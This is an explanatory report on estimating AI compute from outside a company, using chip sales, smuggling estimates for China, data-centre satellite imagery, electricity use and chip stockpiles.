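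A supplier's accounts can show how much of a contract has started. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in 2025. In early 2026 CoreWeave reported quarterly revenue of about $2 billion, with 45 per cent from one customer, 20 per cent from another and no more than 10 per cent from anyone else. The two largest customers were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's eventual rate.

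### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and some buyers evade the rules by routing chips through other countries. This smuggling affects estimates of how many chips China has, but it has little effect on the world total, because Nvidia records the sale wherever the chip ends up.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A smuggler in Malaysia has good reason to hide a shipment, but the importer in China has less reason to lie because selling the chips there is legal. At the prices in one large American prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents.

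A seizure in 2026 shows how such a gap could arise. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The shippers had declared them as computer components and meant to send them on to another Asian country. If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia would have recorded components leaving, while the buyer's country might have recorded servers arriving. About 250 shipments of that size would account for the whole gap.

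Trade codes are too broad to give a definite count of AI chips. Nvidia files its complete AI servers under code 8471.50 and its graphics cards under 8473.30, but TrendForce (2025) says these codes cannot clearly separate AI servers from basic laptops. Two countries' records can also disagree without any wrongdoing. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally made American imports from China look larger than China's reported exports to the United States.

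Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that:

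- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million of it reached China.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

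Epoch AI discounts the allegations, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its article gives the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The median is about 25 per cent in both places, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This calculation gives 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, provides some support for assuming that much smuggling goes undetected. It examined six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

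The other calculation starts with vendors inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, usually 204 to 12,000. It then adds chips that buyers import without a vendor. The result is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Both calculations give estimates in the hundreds of thousands, but they share some cases, so they are not fully independent and the combined interval may be too narrow. Other published estimates add little support. ChinaTalk's estimate, with a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents, built on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting sellers.

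Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Including smuggled chips raises the estimate to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

### How companies divide their compute

Even with an exact chip count, outsiders would still have to guess how a company divides its compute between serving customers, running experiments and final training runs. The table combines figures, in billions of dollars, from the companies, press reports and Epoch AI's estimates.

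| Company and period | Total compute | Serving users | Research, training and internal use | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 6.8 | about 1.8 | about 5 | about 0.5 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 16.3 | about 8 | about 8 | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 | unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.95 | up to 3.0 | at least 5.9 | unknown |

In the first row, the serving share is whatever remains after research. Epoch AI takes Anthropic's 2025 split from press reports. For 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.38 billion on serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost at most another $640 million.

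Only one row has a figure for final runs, about 7 per cent of that year's total, and that figure is an estimate. Denain and Wu's figure for MiniMax falls from 22.6 per cent of research compute to about 12 per cent if they leave out its video models. They estimate that the largest video model cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. They also have to allow for the delay between paying for a run and releasing the result, so they compare each period's spending with the models released up to a quarter later.

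The split can also change quickly. Research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but half in 2025. Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same chip could serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night.

### What one run costs

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or 1.6 per cent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion bill for half a year. Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3 an hour puts the share at 1.2 to 2.4 per cent. If half the FLOP came from reinforcement learning at 10 rather than 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take 175 million hours and cost $350 million at $2 an hour, still only 4 per cent of the bill.

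Anthropic's spending is therefore no evidence against its statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A dozen models of 10^26 FLOP each would cost $1.7 billion at $140 million per model, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on research, training and internal use in those six months.

A company may use only a small share of its chips for one training run, though people often treat the size of its fleet and the size of the run as conflicting claims. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, while SemiAnalysis attributed roughly 50,000 to the company. Both figures can be true, since the run would have needed only about 4 per cent of the fleet. If the run lasted two months, it used about 0.7 per cent of the chip time that such a fleet provides in a year. An outsider who assumed that all 50,000 chips were used to train V3 for those two months would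 have overestimated its compute by a factor of 24.

A single run may not use all the chips in a cluster, even one built for training. In late 2024 Meta put together 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, but Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, used 32,000.

An exact count of Anthropic's chips would barely improve an outside estimate of the compute in one of its final training runs. If the company had exactly 1.19 million H100-equivalents throughout a year, and research took 60 per cent of them, as it did of Anthropic's 2025 spending, about 714,000 would be used for research. If final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of that research share, they would occupy 71,000 to 161,000 H100-equivalents at any time. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, these would perform 9×10^26 to 2×10^27 FLOP in a year. An outsider would still have to guess how many models shared that total.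 Four equal runs could be as large as 5×10^26 FLOP each, and twelve could be as small as 7×10^25. That range amounts to an error factor of about 2.6 either way, and including Epoch AI's uncertainty about the size of the fleet raises it only to about 2.8.

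## What do electricity use and satellite images reveal?

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs rows of outdoor cooling equipment to remove it. Outsiders can count that equipment in satellite images and estimate how much power the site can supply to its computers, usually to within a factor of about 1.4. They can then estimate the number of chips, though less precisely. Outsiders can learn much less about a single training run from electricity use, because the run may occupy a small part of a site and looks much like other heavy use of the same chips.

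### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure data centres. They get leads from company announcements, news reports and local permits, then look for the site from above. Outdoor cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, the researchers can also count the fans on each cooling unit. Two formulas turn the count into chips:

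power for computing = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × other computing overhead)

Epoch AI estimates the heat removed per cooling unit from curves it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking around the AI chips. For Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, this overhead is a factor of 1.82, because the server draws 10.2 kilowatts and its chips draw 5.6 of them. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, for a total of about 1,450 watts per H100. Cooling and other building loads add 20 to 40 per cent at peak, bringing the total to as much as about 2,030 watts.

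For its database of models, Epoch AI uses a simpler formula:

power draw = number of chips × power per chip × 1.82 × 1.08

The 1.08 is the building's overhead, based on Google's reports of its own efficiency, and the result is 1,376 watts per H100. This lower figure suits an efficient building in average weather, while the higher one is what a site must be able to supply per H100 on a hot day. Dividing a site's peak capacity by 1,376 watts would therefore overcount its H100s by a quarter to a half.

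Each step adds some error. Based on specifications alone, the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2, but Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 1.5 for a 90 per cent interval. Server overhead matters less, since it averages 1.79 across the hardware in Epoch AI's models database. Floor area is too imprecise to use in the formulas, but it can help identify implausible results. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

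The type of chip can matter more than any of these, as with the company-wide counts. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), *Colossus 2* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Data centers*.

| Site | Main chips | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 139 | 100,000 | 72,000 |
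| Colossus 2, October 2025 | Nvidia GB200 | 239 | 278,000 | 116,000 |
| New Carlisle, late 2026 | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 79,000 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |

100 megawatts of power can support between 48,000 and 116,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip. Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from who owns the site and when it opened.

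### How the estimates compare with operators' figures

Epoch AI covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. It estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, and some are in China and Malaysia. Sites under 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling to count.

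The cleanest check comes from a Google building in Omaha, where Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow, which converts to 212 megawatts. At other sites, Epoch AI's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values, such as the power implied by a known number of chips. But it had tuned its model on the reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

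In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, in Memphis, had reached 1 gigawatt, but Epoch AI could see only enough cooling for 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The stock-market filing by SpaceX, whose AI division owns the site, supports the lower figure. It lists a first cluster of 110,000 GB200 chips using 210 megawatts and a second of 110,000 GB300s using 220 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks the second was running only by April.

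With the next expansion, which Epoch AI dates to June, SpaceX's figures in the filing add up to at least 830 megawatts for the servers, or about 946 with other computing equipment. The estimate from the cooling equipment was about 850 megawatts, 10 per cent below the 946 figure. The comparison wasn't blind, because Epoch AI used the images to work out when each cluster in the filing had started.

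Agreement at other sites is weaker evidence. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site, at 340 megawatts and about 230,000 chips. Anthropic, which rents the whole site, reported "more than 300 megawatts" and over 220,000 chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). But Epoch AI had relied partly on Musk's chip counts, and Anthropic's numbers may also have come from SpaceX. An estimate based on the cooling equipment alone gave a much wider range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

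Oracle told investors that six buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 618 megawatts. That is exactly six times the 103 megawatts per building in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), but the 103 came from Crusoe, the site's developer, so the match is weak evidence that outside estimates are accurate. The spread among the six sources Epoch AI consulted on each building's total power, including cooling, is a better guide to the uncertainty. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

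### How much electricity one run needs

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million H100-hours, or 97 gigawatt-hours at 1,376 watts per chip. This is a maximum for 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, because the calculation uses full rated power for every chip throughout the run. The figures below change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Energy for 10^26 FLOP (GWh) |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 40 per cent utilisation | 97 |
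| Utilisation of 30 per cent | 129 |
| Utilisation of 50 per cent | 77 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 48 |
| GB200s, at the server power in SpaceX's filing | 57 |

Even an exact reading of a training run's electricity use would leave its compute uncertain by a factor of more than two, unless an outsider also knew which chips and number format the run used.

Spread over 90 days, the 97 gigawatt-hours would supply an average of 45 megawatts, enough to run about 33,000 H100s. Because 45 megawatts is less than a twentieth of a one-gigawatt site's power, the site's total power use would be very weak evidence of whether a run this size took place there.

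Few developers have published energy figures that can be used to test outside estimates, but AI21 Labs did in 2024. Scaling the 97 gigawatt-hours down to AI21's training compute of 6×10^23 FLOP gives 580,000 kilowatt-hours, just inside its reported range of 570,000 to 760,000. The match would be stronger evidence if AI21 had said it metered the energy, since a developer can calculate energy use from chip-hours just as an outsider can.

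Disclosed energy figures can also mislead when it is unclear which equipment they cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. BLOOM's developers used 384 A100 chips rated at 400 watts each, or 154 kilowatts in total, so the figure appears to cover only the chips. Servers and cooling would roughly double it. An outsider who assumed the figure already included them would infer about half the true number of chips.

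Comparisons meant for the public are even harder to convert into energy figures. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as powering a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. At Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day for an average household, the town's homes would use only about 17 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a year. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP, which implies 240 to 480 gigawatt-hours on H100s, depending on the number format. The comparison makes sense only if it includes all the town's energy, such as petrol and industrial fuel. On that basis, Americans use about 80 megawatt-hours each per year, or 320 gigawatt-hours for 4,000 people.

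### Rated capacity, contracted power and actual load

A site's rated capacity is what its equipment can handle, its contracted power is what a supplier has agreed to deliver, and its load is what it draws at a given moment. These differed widely at Colossus 1. By May 2025, xAI had asked the Memphis utility for 300 megawatts but was receiving 150, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI estimates that the site already had 278 megawatts of computing equipment. Gas turbines on the site could make up the difference. Aerial photographs had shown 35 of them a month earlier, although xAI's permits covered 15. An outsider relying on either the utility's deliveries or the permits would have underestimated the site's power.

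By the following year, the supply figures overstated how much power the computing equipment needed. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts about 500 megawatts of supply, with 300 from the grid and 198 from the remaining turbines. The computing equipment needs at most 340 megawatts, and cooling and spare capacity account for the rest.

Images can still help check promises of future power. A third substation at Colossus 1 looked about as large as one the utility had labelled as 150 megawatts, so an analyst could guess that it would supply the same amount. The utility's plans confirmed the guess.

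A building that looks finished may not be running yet. Two more buildings at Abilene looked complete on 24 March 2026, but Oracle's statement in late April that 200 megawatts were operational implied that only the first two were in use. Epoch AI assumes that the new pair started about a month later. Counting them in March would have doubled the estimate of the site's working capacity. Company announcements can also be premature. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said that its steel structures were complete, but satellite images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August.

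A running site rarely draws its full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that sites use, on average, 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Colossus 1 probably lost some capacity for part of late 2025, while its owner replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its capacity estimate from 340 to 268 megawatts for about seven weeks, although the chips presumably stayed in place.

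### What heat can add

Ordinary satellite images contain a few signs of activity. At Huawei's Horinger site in northern China, Epoch AI looked for the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in images and for water vapour above the cooling towers. These signs show that equipment is running but not how hard. Epoch AI estimated how full one planned building will be from the reported 76 per cent rack occupancy of the surrounding district.

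Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, so they can pick out warm equipment. In December 2025 the London company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas. The company said the image showed which substations and cooling systems were under load, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the satellite's camera had failed before the image's release. SatVu launched a replacement satellite in March 2026.

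Estimating a data centre's power use from its surface temperature is difficult, because sun and wind also change the temperature of a roof, and cooling towers carry away much of their heat in water vapour. Studies of the surrounding land don't offer a usable measure either. One that covered more than 6,000 data centres found that the surface warmed by an average of 3.6°F (2°C) after they opened, according to Paddison (2026), in *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers*. Another, near Tokyo, found that the surface at its main site had cooled by about the same amount, according to Head Topics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a partisan account. Replacing soil or vegetation with a pale roof can change surface temperature regardless of what the computers are doing.

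Thermal drones get closer than satellites, but people can still read too much into their images. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from the monitoring company SynMax, reported heat across all the cooling equipment at Abilene's first two buildings. It concluded that both were fully operational and called the heat definitive evidence of live AI work. Epoch AI saw construction equipment around the second building in late September 2025 and dates its full operation to December. Both observations could be accurate if the second building was partly in use, but the heat could not have shown what the chips were computing.

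### Why yearly totals cannot separate training from use

Chips training a model and chips answering customers draw power from the same supply, so a yearly total combines the two uses. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word prompt, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. At that rate, about 160 billion such answers would use as much energy as the 97 gigawatt-hours for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

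National totals are even less useful. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 large American data centres used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025, depending on how heavily they were used (Brownstein, *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*). The 31 terawatt-hour gap is enough electricity for about 320 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The team also had to assume each site's capacity and could not separate AI from other computing (New Atlas, *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*). Electricity demand from data centres rose 17 per cent in 2025 (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*), but that growth could have come from training, customers' use of AI models or ordinary cloud services.

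Hourly records would reveal more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that data centres draw a high, flat load around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. That helps to find a data centre, but climate simulations can produce the same flat load as AI training. Ansari reports that software has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy by combining power readings with network traffic and measurements from the chips. The operators cooperated in those tests, and nobody has systematically tested the method on work disguised to avoid detection. Ansari found no published estimate of how often an observer using power readings alone would mistake other work for training. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of the work is the same.

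## How can stockpiles and idle capacity hide actual use?

Sales figures include chips after delivery, but a chip does no work until its owner has a building with enough power and cooling. By Epoch AI's estimates, 4 to 8 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. An outsider who treats purchases as use will overestimate how much computing took place and may think growth has stopped when it hasn't.

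### Stocks, purchases and use

For goods that people consume, such as oil, a simple identity links use to stocks:

use in a period = opening stock + acquisitions − disposals − closing stock

A refinery that starts the year with 10 million barrels, buys 100 million, resells 5 million and ends with 20 million has processed 85 million.

Oil statisticians call the national version apparent consumption, which is production plus imports, minus exports and any increase in stocks. The method misleads when outsiders can't see the stocks. Suppose a country produces 4 million barrels a day, imports 11 million and puts 1 million of the total into unreported tanks. Analysts will calculate consumption of 15 million barrels a day instead of the true 14 million. If the country later stops filling the tanks and imports 1 million less, they will report a fall in consumption that never happened.

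Using a chip doesn't consume it, so chips need a different identity:

use in a period = installed chips × hours × utilisation

Multiplying the result by the chips' peak speed gives FLOP, as in the hardware calculation for a single run. Unlike a barrel of oil, which adds to use once, a chip adds to use in every period from its installation to its retirement. Purchases therefore correspond to growth in capacity, and only after a delay. Stored oil can still be burned next year, but the hours a chip spends in a warehouse are lost, even if the chip works for years afterwards.

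Apparent consumption, which is purchases minus the increase in warehouse stock, gives the number of chips installed but not how much they are used, and outsiders seldom know the warehouse stock.

### A buyer who installs more slowly than it buys

Suppose a company buys 100,000 H100s a quarter for a year but can install only 60,000 a quarter. It then stops buying and works through the backlog.

| End of quarter | Bought so far | Installed so far | Waiting |
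|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 180,000 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 240,000 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 400,000 | 360,000 | 40,000 |
| 7 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

At the end of the year, purchases overstate the installed fleet of 240,000 chips by 160,000, or two-thirds. The fleet then keeps growing for another 2.7 quarters, to 400,000 chips, even though purchases have fallen to zero, which suggests that growth has stopped.

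If the company buys and installs chips at a steady pace, an average of 120,000 run during the first year, compared with 200,000 if every chip had run from delivery. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the difference is about 10^27 FLOP, enough for ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. In the second year the company buys no chips, but an average of 347,000 run, 2.9 times as many as in the first year. An outsider relying on purchases would think the number had only doubled.

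No fixed delay, such as the half a quarter to two quarters that Epoch AI assumes, would fit this buyer, because the queue keeps getting longer. The company installs its first chips at once, while the last ones wait 2.7 quarters. Assuming a one-quarter delay gives an estimate of 300,000 installed chips at the end of the year, 25 per cent too high, while assuming two quarters gives 200,000, 17 per cent too low.

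There is little evidence on how long chips actually wait between sale and use. Epoch AI relies partly on reports from CoreWeave, which at first gave a gap of about three months between delivery and earning revenue, then "within weeks" by late 2025. But the wait can begin before that delivery, because a chipmaker may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer. Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. Overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025.

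Even with the correct average wait between sale and use, an estimate of how many chips are running can be wrong if some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If the total number sold triples every year, 56 per cent of all chips sold are running at any time. Assuming that every chip waits a year gives 33 per cent, and using the true average of eight months gives 48 per cent, which is still too low.

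### What nuclear accounting can and cannot offer

Nuclear inspectors deal with uncertain stocks by measuring them at regular intervals. For each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the measured stock rarely matches the records exactly, because scales and samples are imprecise. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency expects a standard error of about 1 per cent. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Sealed fuel assemblies are easier to account for, because inspectors can count them and any missing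 assembly needs an explanation.

Chips, like nuclear fuel assemblies, have serial numbers, and anyone with access to the building can count them. Nvidia did this kind of accounting when it found about 50,000 of the cloud company Megaspeed's chips missing. Outsiders without access can't be nearly as exact. Epoch AI's model came within about 7 per cent of Nvidia's own sales total, but 7 per cent of the 13 million H100-equivalents Nvidia had sold is about 900,000.

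Computation is harder to account for than chips, and in that way resembles the plutonium solution. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 3.1×10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. An error of one percentage point in the measured utilisation changes the estimate by 7.7×10^24 FLOP, about three-quarters of the European Union's threshold.

The nuclear method also depends on the fact that plutonium removed from a plant will be missing at the next stocktake. Chips used for a month on an undeclared training run are still in their racks afterwards, so counting them can reveal missing hardware but not past use.

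### Chips waiting for power

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He called this "my problem today" and blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power ready for servers. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) notes that he did not say which data centres were affected. He also gave no number of chips, so his remark shows that a backlog existed but can't be used to correct an estimate of how many chips Microsoft was running.

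Internal emails from August 2026, reviewed by Business Insider, show that Amazon Web Services (AWS) expected $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks that month, before the sites meant to house them were ready, and another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that some sites had floor space but not enough electricity, and that at least one team saw no clear way to get the equipment from warehouse to data centre. Amazon denied that it lacked a deployment plan and said that keeping finished hardware near its destination was good practice. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that the reporting does not establish that all the incoming equipment is idle.

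To stop the backlog of waiting racks growing, Amazon would have to bring racks into service as fast as they arrive. IBTimes UK reports that each rack holds 72 AI chips and draws up to 142 kilowatts. If a rack costs about $4 million, $5 billion buys 1,250 racks with 90,000 chips, or about 228,000 H100-equivalents. The later deliveries would add 750 racks a month, so Amazon would need up to 107 megawatts of new power every month, equivalent to a site the size of Colossus 1 about every three months.

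Infobae reports a much larger guess for the whole industry from Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, who said in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips might be in storage or without power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At roughly $40,000 each, its price for the B300, those chips would be worth about $240 billion. A two-quarter delay, the longest Epoch AI assumes, would leave about $120 billion of Nvidia chips waiting. Other makers' chips would add to that, but Zitron's range still looks high unless delays have become much longer.

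Epoch AI argues that a lasting shortage of powered buildings would eventually reduce chip orders, so healthy sales suggest there was no severe backlog of uninstalled chips in the recent past. This check is reasonable over several years but less reliable over a few quarters, because companies may secure future supply by buying chips they can't yet install.

News reports often call these chips "dark GPUs". Singh (2026), in *Explained*, uses the term for chips that a company has bought but cannot switch on or cannot fully use. The two conditions affect different terms of the identity. A chip in a warehouse reduces the installed fleet, while a running chip that spends half its time waiting for data reduces utilisation. An outsider working from a single total for dark GPUs could therefore subtract chips that are already doing some work.

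### Chinese purchases before export controls

Buyers also stockpile chips when they expect a government to cut off supply. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules on sales to China, and Chinese companies rushed to buy it before new restrictions took effect in April 2025. Published figures describe different stages of those purchases. The last column assumes $12,000 per chip.

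| What the figure measures | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies, January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | 1.3 million |
| Amount sought by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Over $12 billion | 1 million |
| Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April | $4.6 billion | 380,000 |
| Further sales that the new rule blocked that quarter | $2.5 billion | 210,000 |

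The order figure comes from Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, and the sales figures come from NVIDIA (2025). An outsider who counted the orders as deliveries would have overestimated that quarter's shipments by a factor of about 3.5.

It is less clear how many chips the three companies actually obtained. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that they aimed to buy a million and had begun preparing in 2024. Klotz's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* says they had reportedly accumulated about a million, but also that the ban came a month before the last deliveries were due. Klotz attributes the buying mainly to demand for computing power, including Tencent's use of DeepSeek's model in its WeChat app, so the companies may have started using many of the "stockpiled"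 chips immediately. Each H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's rated speed, so a million H20s count as about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

Chips, unlike fuel, aren't used up, so a company can train one model after another on the same stock. Deng's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* reports that in November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations". Eighteen months later, Tencent said its earlier purchases would last "a few more generations", according to KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*. Tencent did buy more chips, but it could have kept training new models without them. Its statements don't limit how large those models could be, because it didn't say how long each would take to train.

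In late 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Counting the stored chips would add half to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents for China's legal imports and domestic production up to the end of 2025, but mainland developers could not yet use any of them. If Beijing approved the imports, China's capacity could rise sharply without any new sale by Nvidia.

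### Huawei's stores of dies and memory

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled parts as well as finished products. An Ascend chip needs one or more dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each part goes into only one chip, so the identity for consumable goods applies.

TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, along with enough memory for over a year of production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of dies above 2.9 million and estimates that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign memory. Samsung alone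 shipped 7 million of those stacks in December 2024, after the United States announced its controls but before it required full compliance.

Both totals are counts of parts, not finished chips. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* calls the dies chips, but Huawei still had to package them with memory. Each 910C uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so output is limited by whichever part runs out first. Before any manufacturing losses, the 2.9 million dies would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, and the 13 million stacks for about 1.6 million.

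Epoch AI uses the stock identity to estimate how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Epoch assumes that one in five chips fails during packaging, which wastes the memory inside.

| Step | Memory stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China after the late-2024 buying rush | 13.0 |
| Huawei's assumed share, 80 per cent | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | −1.5 |
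| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because it is a small difference between large numbers. Huawei would have had enough memory left for only 150,000 more chips if it received 70 per cent of the supply, and for 410,000 if it received 90 per cent. The effect is the same if the share of chips that survive packaging is 70 or 90 per cent instead of 80.

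Estimates of Huawei's output differ even more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American trade official, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Nvidia told the government to expect Huawei to sell 1 million, according to The Wire China. The lowest and highest figures both came from interested parties. Kessler was answering lawmakers worried that China was catching up, while Nvidia wanted permission to compete with Huawei in China.

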